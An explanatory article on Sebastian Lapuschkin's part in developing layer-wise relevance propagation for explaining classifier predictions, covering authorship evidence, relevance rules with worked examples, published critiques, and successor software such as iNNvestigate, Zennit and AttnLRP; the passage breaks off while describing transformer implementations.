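# Sebastian Lapuschkin's part in layer-wise relevance propagation and the LRP Toolbox

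## Who Sebastian Lapuschkin is and what he did in the 2015 paper

Sebastian Lapuschkin, who works on explainable AI at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, is the first author of the 2015 paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), where he is listed as Sebastian Bach. LRP is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained model. If a model gives a photograph a high score for "cat", LRP passes that score backwards through the model's computations, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it, called the pixel's relevance. Positive relevance counts for the predicted class and negative relevance counts against it.

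Two publication lists show that Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person. His own list, hosted by Fraunhofer HHI, has the 2015 paper under "Bach S" and later work under "Lapuschkin S". The computer science bibliography dblp also keeps a single record, *Sebastian Lapuschkin*, for both names. One paper there, "Analyzing Classifiers: Fisher Vectors and Deep Neural Networks", appears twice with the same four co-authors, by Sebastian Bach as a 2015 preprint and by Sebastian Lapuschkin in the proceedings of a 2016 conference. Another 2016 conference paper still has the old name. The 2015 LRP paper is missing from dblp's record, but the HHI list ties it to him directly. The LRP Toolbox, the software that Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) described a year later, therefore has the same first author as the method.

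### The models that LRP explains

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class. In the simplest case it is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one number. If the class is "cat", a number above zero means that a cat is present, a number below zero means that it is absent, and zero means the greatest uncertainty. Developers train the classifier on example images, each with a label for the whole image. The labels do not mark which pixels show the cat, and the trained classifier returns only the number.

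Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of small computing units called neurons. The inventors of LRP give a compact definition in a patent application, available as the Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2017). A neuron $j$ takes the outputs $a_i$ of the neurons that feed it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds the products and a constant $b_j$, and puts the sum through a nonlinear function $g$:

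$$a_j = g\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The result $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. A weight determines how strongly one neuron acts on another. Training fixes the weights, so they are the same for every image, while the activations vary. The pixel values enter at the first layer of neurons and the score comes out at the last. In the inventors' example, a network classifies a photograph as a shark, and the user learns the answer but not that the fin was the main reason for it.

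The 2015 paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also deals with an older kind of image classifier, the Bag of Words model. The name comes from text analysis, where a program can classify a document by its words, regardless of their order. Bach, Binder and colleagues break the image version into three stages. First, the program computes local features, which are lists of numbers that describe the shape, colour or texture of small regions. Second, once, during training, it looks for typical representatives among these features, for instance by clustering them, to serve as "visual words". Third, it compares all the local features of an image with the visual words and pools the results into one list, with an entry for each word. Depending on the model, the pooling takes an average or keeps only the strongest match.

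A classifier then scores the list. The paper's standard case is a support vector machine, whose score is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, k(x_i, x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the pooled list instead of the raw image. The function $k$, the kernel, measures how similar that list is to the list $x_i$ of a training image, $y_i$ is that training image's label, and $\alpha_i$ and $b$ are numbers the model has learned. Bag of Words models look dated now, but in 2015 they were still a serious alternative to neural networks. Lapuschkin and his co-authors report that, in their experience, these models did well when there were few training images, while neural networks risked fitting a small sample too closely. But pooling mixes together evidence from all over the image before the model produces a score, so tracing the score back to individual pixels takes some work.

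That work produces a heatmap, which shows the relevance of each pixel as a colour. An early example from the same Berlin circle is in a patent with a 2011 priority date, *Method and System for the Automatic Analysis of an Image* (Klauschen, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2017). The patent describes turning a microscope image of tissue grey and overlaying it with red where a pixel adds evidence for cancer, blue where it adds evidence against, and green where it adds little either way.

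### Gradient and contribution

Before LRP, a common way to explain a prediction was to compute a gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-author of the 2015 paper, had co-written a 2010 paper that took this approach. LRP instead estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score the classifier actually gave.

A pixel's gradient can differ greatly from its contribution to the score. For example, suppose a classifier for two-pixel images computes the score $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and an image has a black first pixel (0) and a bright second pixel (10). The score is 5. The gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the score is four times as sensitive to the first, even though all 5 points came from the second. The gradient is useful for deciding which pixel to alter to move the score, but not for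 finding where the score came from.

The case against gradients is stronger for real classifiers, which are not linear. Bach and colleagues point out that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there, so a high score can go with a flat slope. They also want to explain a prediction relative to the inputs for which $f$ is zero, where the classifier is most uncertain. Following the gradient need not lead to the nearest such input. It may lead to a local peak where the score still has the same sign, which helps the user little in understanding why the image ended up on its side of the boundary.

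This second reason creates a difficulty, because contributions now have to be measured from a reference point. The paper's first proposal, called Taylor-type decomposition, makes that point explicit. It takes an input $x_0$ with a score of zero, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the difference between the actual image and $x_0$. The products add up, at least approximately, to the score. But many inputs score zero, and the result depends on which one is used. In the toy example, an all-black image as $x_0$ gives the two pixels shares of 0 and 5. The zero-scoring point closest to the image gives them about 4.7 and 0.3, which is nearly the reverse. That point also has a negative brightness for the first pixel, so it isn't a valid image. Lapuschkin and his co-authors recommend a point close to the image for the sake of accuracy, but leave the exact choice open.

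LRP, their second proposal, doesn't need the extra point. It uses the activations and weights from the prediction itself and requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the output score. In the toy example, dividing the score in proportion to each pixel's contribution gives 0 and 5.

### His part in the paper

Lapuschkin, then named Bach, wrote the paper with Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Müller and Wojciech Samek. *PLOS ONE* received it in May 2014 and published it in July 2015. At the time, Lapuschkin belonged to machine learning groups at Fraunhofer HHI and the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin. The title page lists him first but marks him and Binder as equal contributors. He, Müller and Samek are the corresponding authors.

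At the end of the paper the authors state who did what:

| Task | Authors named for it |
|---|---|
| Theoretical framework | Bach, Binder, Montavon, Samek |
| Design of the experiments | all six |
| Running of the experiments | Bach, Binder, Montavon |
| Writing | all six |
| Revision | all except Klauschen |
| Figures | all except Müller |
| Finding and making images | Bach, Binder, Montavon |
| Code for MNIST (handwritten digits) | Bach, Montavon |
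| Code for Bag of Words models | Bach, Binder |
| Code for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | Binder |

Lapuschkin and Binder are each missing from only one line, Lapuschkin from the ImageNet code and Binder from the MNIST code, which fits the mark on the title page rather well. The lines for code are perhaps the most informative, since they name one or two people each, while "writing" covers everybody. According to these lines, Lapuschkin programmed the method for both families of models, working with Binder on Bag of Words classifiers and with Montavon on a neural network that recognizes digits. Binder alone wrote the code for the heatmaps of ImageNet photographs, such as the rooster with its highlighted comb, for a network that others had already trained.

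The statement is less helpful about the theory. It lists four people, not including Klauschen and Müller, without specifying who thought of passing relevance backwards, who insisted that it add up, or who wrote down the first formula.

### Patents and later accounts of credit

Part of the idea is older than the 2015 paper. The tissue patent of Klauschen and colleagues already describes an analysis of "how much each pixel contributes to the score" for Bag of Words features. Its inventors are Klauschen, Motoaki Kawanabe, Müller and Binder. Lapuschkin is not among them, and his earliest publication in dblp, on detecting anomalies in cloud applications, dates from 2014. In the 2015 paper's declaration of competing interests, Lapuschkin and his co-authors list this earlier application under the names of Binder, Klauschen and Müller, and add that it does not deal with neural networks.

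A second patent application, filed on 20 March 2015 while the journal was still reviewing the paper, does cover neural networks. The US version, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2018), names Bach (now Lapuschkin), Samek, Müller, Binder and Montavon as inventors, in that order, and the Fraunhofer society and TU Berlin as applicants. The claims cover the backward redistribution of a network's score and particular formulas for it. According to the European Patent Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021), the European patent dates from 28 July 2021. Under US law, an inventor must have helped to conceive what at least one claim covers, so the inventor list is somewhat better evidence than an author list that he shared in the ideas, but it doesn't show which of the 35 claims each inventor contributed to.

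Together, the two applications suggest that Binder, Müller and Klauschen were working on pixel-wise explanation before Lapuschkin was, and that he helped extend it to neural networks. Neither application shows how much of the extension was his work.

Later accounts from research institutes leave him out when they credit LRP. His own employer, Fraunhofer HHI, attributes the method to a team led by Müller and Samek in its 2025 article *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*. *Explaining the Black Box*, published in October 2025 by the AI centre ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig to announce Binder's appointment as a professor, describes LRP as the result of Binder's collaboration with Müller, Binder's doctoral supervisor at TU Berlin.

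Neither account contradicts the paper. A team's first author need not be one of its two leaders, and an announcement about Binder need not list his co-authors. But these are publicity texts, and they deserve less weight than a statement published with the work by its six authors. The HHI article also describes LRP as the first method to explain the decisions of neural networks systematically, but the 2015 paper has a section on earlier attempts, including one by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus from 2013. The paper and the patents indicate that Lapuschkin was one of two principal authors and one of several people behind the theory. Calling any one of Lapuschkin, Müller, Samek or Binder the inventor of LRP would go too far.

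He continued to work on the method and completed a thesis on it at TU Berlin in 2019. dblp lists the thesis as "Opening the machine learning black box with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation". Fraunhofer HHI now gives his title as Head of the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Group. He shares the title with Samek, who also heads the institute's AI department.

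## How LRP divides a prediction among the inputs

The conservation principle is the requirement that the relevances in every layer add up to the output score $f(x)$:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 consists of the pixels. Bach and colleagues also apply the principle to single neurons. Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from the layer above. It passes all of that relevance on, divided among the neurons that feed it.

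Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints instead of by one algorithm, so any relevance rule that satisfies them counts as LRP, including some useless ones. Conserving the total is therefore no evidence by itself that a heatmap is right. For linear classifiers, they give the example of a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. If the score is $3x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the inputs contribute 3 and −2, for a total of 1. The rule gives them 0.6 and 0.4, which also add up to 1, but both inputs now seem to support the prediction, although the second one lowered the score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, mention two even cruder rules that conserve the total: spreading the score evenly over the image, and putting all of it on the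 first pixel.

### Three relevance rules

Write $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ (activation times weight), and $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ for everything that neuron $j$ takes in, including its bias $b_j$. The basic rule divides $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases, and its hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

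$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2$$

For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the hidden neurons have activations of 4 and 1, and the score is $4 + 2 = 6$. The basic rule therefore gives $h_1$ a relevance of 4 and $h_2$ a relevance of 2. The two inputs contributed 2 each to $h_1$, so each gets 2 from it. They contributed 3 and −2 to $h_2$, for a total of 1. Because $h_2$ has a relevance of 2, these contributions are doubled, and the inputs get 6 and −4 from it. In total, $x_1$ has a relevance of 8 and $x_2$ has −2.

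The portions from $h_2$ are larger than the relevance it had to distribute, because its inputs nearly cancel. When $z_j$ is close to zero, they can grow without bound relative to $R_j$. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j \quad (z_j \ge 0)$$

For negative $z_j$ the rule subtracts $\varepsilon$ instead, so that the denominator always moves away from zero.

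The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Let $p_{ij}$ be the fraction of neuron $j$'s total positive input that comes from neuron $i$, and $n_{ij}$ the same fraction of its total negative input. The bias counts towards the total that matches its sign. The rule of Bach and colleagues is then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \alpha\, p_{ij} R_j + \beta\, n_{ij} R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

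Both fractions are positive, so a negative $\beta$ makes the opposing inputs come out negative. Later papers usually put a minus sign in front of $\beta$ and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The 2015 setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ is therefore the same as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Montavon, Samek and Müller. The two conventions agree when $\beta = 0$.

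Applied to both layers of the small network, the rules give these relevances:

| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 2 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 3.43 | 1.71 | 3.94 | −0.34 | 3.6 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

One way to judge these numbers is to set an input to zero and see how the score changes. By this test, each rule is right about only one input. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the score from 6 to 8, which fits the basic rule's −2 and contradicts the alpha-beta rule's +2. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 6 to 2, which fits the alpha-beta rule's +4 but is only half of the basic rule's +8.

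### Where the total is not conserved

The epsilon rule loses 2.4 of the 6 points in the example. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, nevertheless write that "no relevance is lost or gained" between layers. That is a fair statement of the principle, but several of the formulas from 2015 satisfy it only approximately, as the 2015 paper itself makes clear. Under the basic rule, the portions that neuron $j$ passes down add up to

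$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

If $h_2$ had a bias of 1, its activation would be 2, and the bias would absorb half of its relevance. A negative bias would create relevance instead. Bach and colleagues suggest distributing the missing amount over the inputs if necessary. Under the epsilon rule, the fraction of relevance lost is $(b_j + \varepsilon)/(z_j + \varepsilon)$, so a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs nearly everything.

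The alpha-beta rule needs no $\varepsilon$, but biases still absorb relevance. The rule also needs a convention for neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. In the example, $h_1$ receives no negative contributions, so the second fraction is zero divided by zero. Setting that fraction to zero while leaving $\alpha$ at 2 gives the inputs of $h_1$ twice its relevance.

For the ImageNet network, Bach and colleagues compared three settings on photographs of subjects such as a rooster, a black widow spider, a cat and an espresso cup. The heatmaps had the finest grain and the most negative relevance with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and were coarser and less negative with $\varepsilon = 100$. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ they were mostly positive, as one would expect, because this setting makes the negative portions from each neuron half as large in total as the positive ones.

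Bach and colleagues explain that $\varepsilon$ multiplies a neuron's portions by $|z_j|/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$, which shrinks them most when $z_j$ is close to zero. Those are often neurons whose positive and negative inputs almost cancel, and they produce much of the negative relevance. In the small network, $\varepsilon = 1$ reduces the relevance that $h_2$ passes on by half, but reduces that of $h_1$ by only a fifth. Bach and colleagues call this a qualitative argument, which they checked on a small number of images. They also compared the photographic heatmaps by eye, so the comparison shows that the setting matters a good deal but not which setting is best.

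### The basic rule and the gradient

In the small network, both hidden neurons are active for the given input. The score is then $(2x_1 + x_2) + 2(3x_1 - x_2) = 8x_1 - x_2$, and its gradient is 8 for the first input and −1 for the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 8 and −2, which are exactly the relevances that the basic rule gives.

This holds for every ReLU network without biases. Under the basic rule, a neuron's relevance is its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. One layer down, the activation cancels against the $z_j$ in the denominator, leaving only the weights and the gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extend the result to networks with max-pooling in *When Explanations Lie*, and therefore class the basic rule as a gradient method. The equality also holds with biases if $z_j$ includes them, but the products then no longer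 add up to the score.

The 2015 arguments against gradients still hold, though in a weaker form. They concern the gradient alone, and multiplying it by the input turns sensitivity into a kind of contribution. But for ReLU networks, the basic rule then provides nothing that an ordinary gradient computation couldn't. It also has the gradient's noise, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out is severe in deep networks, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The case for LRP as a separate method therefore depends on the other rules, which need their own justification.

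### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues call their rules heuristic and leave open whether anyone can justify them analytically. Later in 2015, Montavon and colleagues, with Lapuschkin as second author, tried to do so with deep Taylor decomposition. Taylor-type decomposition needs a root point, which is an input where the score is zero, and a good one is hard to find for a whole network. Deep Taylor decomposition instead looks for a root point at each neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below and picks a point where that function is zero. It then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the actual activations and the root point. The products are the portions of relevance assigned to the neurons in the layer below.

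Different root points lead to different rules. For $h_2$, any point with $3x_1 = x_2$ will do. Its relevance of 2 then divides as follows:

| Root point $(x_1, x_2)$ | Portion for $x_1$ | Portion for $x_2$ | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | −4 | basic |
| (0.7, 2.1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | squared weights |
| (2/3, 2) | 2 | 0 | alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | none of these |

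Kindermans and colleagues describe the first correspondence in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). The second root point is the nearest one to the actual input. Montavon and colleagues recommend the third kind for layers that receive only non-negative activations. They find it by shrinking the inputs with positive weights until the neuron just reaches zero. For a one-layer network with biases of zero or below, they prove that the resulting rule is "consistent", meaning it conserves the total and never produces negative relevance. Ruling out negative relevance assumes that no pixel is evidence against the class. The small network violates that assumption, so $x_2$ gets +2 there even though it lowers the score.

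Extending the proof to deep networks also requires assuming that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to this step and to the framework as a whole. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. The usual rules do not ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for a random three-layer network and 1,000 random inputs, and each of the four rules they tested produced some root points outside the input's region. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee.

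They also show, more damagingly, that deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input if the root points stay constant within a region, and can be used to justify any heatmap if they vary with the input, because nothing restricts how they vary. The last row of the table illustrates this, since using a possible input as the root point reverses the split. Deep Taylor decomposition explains what the $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ rule computes, but gives little reason to prefer it.

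### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the class

That rule also has a practical defect. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for explanation methods, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, to see whether the heatmaps change. Sixt and colleagues applied it to LRP and related methods on two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a small one, using 200 images for each. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, the heatmaps stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, had been randomized. In another test, they kept the trained weights and changed the class being explained. For one photograph, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

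They explain that the rule multiplies the relevances by one matrix per layer, and none of these matrices has a negative entry. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every incoming vector into a multiple of the same output vector. This begins to happen in the small network, where $h_1$ splits its relevance evenly and $h_2$ sends everything to $x_1$. The first input therefore gets at least half of the total, however the layer above divides it. Each additional layer narrows the range. Eventually the upper layers can change only the overall scale of the heatmap, which disappears when the software normalizes the colours.

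Negative relevance slows this convergence. The basic rule avoids it entirely, but $\alpha = 2$ with $\beta = 1$ (in the later notation) still converged in the tests. The more extreme $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ converged less on VGG-16, but large values also made the heatmaps rather noisy. So the settings that produce clean heatmaps are largely the ones that lose information about the class.

Binder and colleagues replied in 2022. Five of the six authors, including Lapuschkin, had also co-written the 2015 paper, so they were defending their own method, but much of their argument consists of proofs that anyone can check. They first show that noise can score well in the randomization test. The test compares heatmaps using a structural similarity index, which rates two unrelated noise images as very dissimilar, so a method can appear sensitive to the weights merely because its heatmaps are noisy.

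Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing the upper layers changes a network less than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake surface, no set of weights further up can make that patch relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their formula, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3 percent of the time. In networks such as ResNet, shortcuts called skip connections carry activations past the randomized layer unchanged. When they randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful heatmap ought to stay partly the same too.

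Finally, they ran an occlusion test, which is similar to pixel flipping, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants did much better than the gradient and gradient times input, as did Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization test badly.

The reply is convincing against using the randomization test to rank methods, though Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all. It is less convincing against Sixt and colleagues' example of the cat and the spaniel, which involved no randomization. In 2022, Sixt and Landgraf repeated that kind of test with a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, which they trained to 93.47 percent accuracy. Other researchers had found that the $\alpha = 1$, $\beta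 = 0$ heatmaps highlighted the object a question asked about particularly well. Sixt and Landgraf compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question moved the highlights, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left them visually unchanged. The heatmap could therefore mark the right object without showing why the network answered "cube" rather than "sphere". *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such heatmaps as a picture of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs. That reading fits these results fairly well, but it gives up the idea that relevance is a share of the prediction.

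### Different rules in different layers

In practice, many users mix the rules. Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues, with Lapuschkin as last author, recommended this in 2019 as best practice for image networks. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes the scheme as applying the basic rule to the fully connected layers near the output, where the network compares the classes, and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below. A variant divides relevance evenly in the lowest layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that heatmaps made with mixed rules did change with the class.

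Sixt and colleagues confirmed this only in part. On VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the mixed heatmaps changed with the upper weights, but mainly by becoming stronger in some areas and weaker in others. The fine detail within each area did not change. On ResNet-50, which averages over the whole image just before its single fully connected layer, the heatmaps still converged. Mixing rules therefore helps show roughly where the evidence for a class lies, at least in some networks, but the contours inside a highlighted area may depend little on the class.

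The best mixture also depends on the network. Montavon, Samek and Müller report that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on one image network, CaffeNet, while $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. For networks that classify text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommends the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) still used the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in convolutional ones. It reports more trouble with transformers, a newer type of network that needs its own rules.

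Sixt and Landgraf object that this leaves too much to personal preference. They quote a 2019 overview of LRP, which Lapuschkin co-wrote, as advising users to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. That is a reasonable way to choose a display, but a heatmap that is easy to understand can still be wrong about the network. An alternative is to automate the choice. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to tune LRP for measures such as faithfulness and sparseness, then subtracts a heatmap for all classes from the heatmap for one class to bring out what is specific to that class. Sixt and colleagues had already examined an earlier method that subtracts heatmaps in a similar way and concluded that it did not remove the underlying convergence.

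## What the LRP Toolbox contained and what replaced it

The LRP Toolbox was meant to make relevance rules easy to change, which is necessary for comparing them. Lapuschkin and colleagues submitted a five-page paper on it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2015, and the journal published it in June 2016. The toolbox's working versions are in Lapuschkin's own GitHub account.

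The toolbox contained three implementations of LRP: an extension of Caffe, a C++ framework for neural networks, and stand-alone programs in Python and Matlab. Caffe came with a collection of trained networks, so users could explain a large image classifier without training one. The extension worked right away with GoogleNet, Caffe's own reference network and the VGG CNN models. Many scientists weren't used to C++ and found it hard to experiment with their own rules in it, so Lapuschkin and his co-authors wrote the Python and Matlab versions to be read and modified. These versions also needed fewer external libraries, which helped people who couldn't freely install software on their machines, but at first they handled only fully connected networks. The code has a FreeBSD 2-clause licence, which puts few conditions on its use.

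### From an image to a heatmap

The Python version first loads a trained network and an image, such as a handwritten digit. The network is a list of modules, roughly one per layer. The program passes the image forward through them, and each module stores its inputs and outputs, which the relevance rules use later. The last module returns a score for every class.

The user then picks the class to explain. This is usually the class with the highest score, but the user can also pick a lower-scoring class to see what evidence the network found for it. The program sets the starting relevance by keeping the score of the chosen class and setting all others to zero. It then goes through the list in reverse. Each module takes the relevance of its outputs and returns the relevance of its inputs. The first module returns one number per pixel, and a drawing routine turns these numbers into colours.

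The Caffe version did the same from the command line. It read the rule settings from a configuration file and the list of images from a text file, where each line gave an image's path and the number of the class to explain.

A copy of the toolbox's Python code in another project's repository, *deepimportance code release*, has a separate file for each type of module, such as linear, convolutional and pooling layers. This layout made new rules easy to try. A relevance rule uses only one layer's activations and weights and the relevance arriving from above, so a researcher could rewrite the backward step for linear layers without changing anything else. The conservation principle also helps to find programming errors, because in a network without biases the basic rule should give the same total relevance after every module.

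According to the release notes in the toolbox's repository, version 1.2.0 added convolutional networks to the stand-alone versions and let users set the rule for each layer, which is necessary for mixing rules. Version 1.3.0 added Python 3 support, optional GPU support and newly recommended rule settings. The Caffe version remained hard to install and ran only on the CPU. The toolbox's notes direct users to a successor, iNNvestigate, which they describe as more than 500 times faster. Much of that difference presumably comes from running on a GPU.

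### iNNvestigate and Zennit

*iNNvestigate Neural Networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) addressed a different problem, the work needed to compare explanation methods. By then there were many, often without a reference implementation. The iNNvestigate library put LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, several gradient methods and others behind one interface. The user passes it a network built with Keras, a popular Python framework, and names a method. The library handles the backward pass, so someone adding a new method writes only what differs from the standard one. It also includes pixel flipping, for comparing methods by numbers instead of by eye. Alber and colleagues call what the library does "analyzing" rather than "explaining" or "interpreting", since the methods rest on different assumptions.

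Keras users could now run LRP easily, but customizing which rules it applied to which layers was still awkward. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, made such customization the main purpose of Zennit, a package for the PyTorch framework. PyTorch computes gradients by going backward through a network layer by layer, the same route LRP takes. Zennit attaches a function called a hook to each layer. When PyTorch reaches the layer, the hook replaces the usual gradient step with a relevance rule, so a user who requests a gradient gets relevances instead.

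Two other parts of Zennit deal with problems the toolbox largely left to its users. A "composite" assigns rules to layers by their type, name or position. One built-in composite uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers, the gamma rule (which favours positive contributions) in convolutional layers, and a special rule for pixels in the first layer. A "canonizer" temporarily rewrites the network into a form the rules can handle. Many networks, for instance, follow a linear layer with batch normalization, which rescales the activations. In a trained network the two steps are equivalent to one linear layer, but some rules give different relevances when applied to the steps separately, so Zennit merges them first.

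Anders and colleagues compared Zennit with four other packages and found that only iNNvestigate could also assign different rules to different layers. Captum, the broader PyTorch package, offered only the epsilon rule. Zennit's developers made this comparison using the criteria they built it to meet, but the evidence on mixed rules supports those criteria. Zennit requires every operation in the model, including activation functions, to be a PyTorch module, according to its README. Anders and colleagues released two companion programs with Zennit. CoRelAy runs analyses such as clustering over large sets of heatmaps and stores intermediate results for reuse, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser next to the original images.

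Lapuschkin is the second of ten authors on the iNNvestigate paper and the last of five on the Zennit paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. The code for both packages is in the GitHub accounts of their first authors, Maximilian Alber and Christopher Anders. This suggests that he moved from writing the software to supervising others who wrote it, but it doesn't prove who wrote the code.

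### Why attention needed new rules

Language models posed a harder problem than a change of framework. Most of them are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention layers to pass information between them. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights. With the vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key,

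$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The older relevance rules assume that a neuron adds up activations multiplied by fixed weights. Here the weights $A$ also depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide credit between $A$ and $V$. The softmax function that produces the weights is also a problem because each output is $1/N$ even when all $N$ inputs are zero, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. Transformers also contain normalization layers that divide activations by a measure of their size. Expanding such a layer around the actual input leaves nearly all of the relevance in the constant term.

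In 2022 Ameen Ali and colleagues, including Montavon and Müller but not Lapuschkin, proposed treating the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization layers as constants. This variant, CP-LRP, makes the layers linear, so the older rules work again. But the queries and keys get no relevance, so the explanation doesn't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, sent relevance through the attention weights as well. Lapuschkin is the sixth of seven authors and, with Samek, one of two corresponding authors. Their rule for a product of two activations gives half of the relevance to each factor. For the softmax they use a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which gives

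$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j'\Big)$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs, $s_i$ the outputs and $R_i'$ the relevances of the outputs. For normalization they keep the earlier solution, which passes relevance through unchanged, and derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 0, which gives outputs of 0.88 and 0.12, and the relevance is 1 for the first output and 0 for the second. The first input then gets $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$, the second gets nothing, and 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing part to a hidden bias, on the grounds that the softmax has a nonzero output even for zero input. They report that most earlier rules, which enforced conservation at the softmax, could become numerically unstable. Giving up conservation to avoid this instability is reasonable, but the sum of the relevances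 means less than it did in 2015.

### Software for transformers

LXT is the software for AttnLRP. Its documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers (LXT)*, warns that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. It attributes this restriction to the BSD 3-clause licence, but the standard text of that licence doesn't mention patents, so the restriction would have to come from the patent itself.

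Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, a paper from Lapuschkin's department with him as fourth author, found a simpler way to program the rules. It builds on the link between LRP and gradient times input. To give each factor of a product half of the relevance, they rewrite the product as

$$z_a z_b = \tfrac12 z_a z_b + \big[\tfrac12 z_a z_b\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

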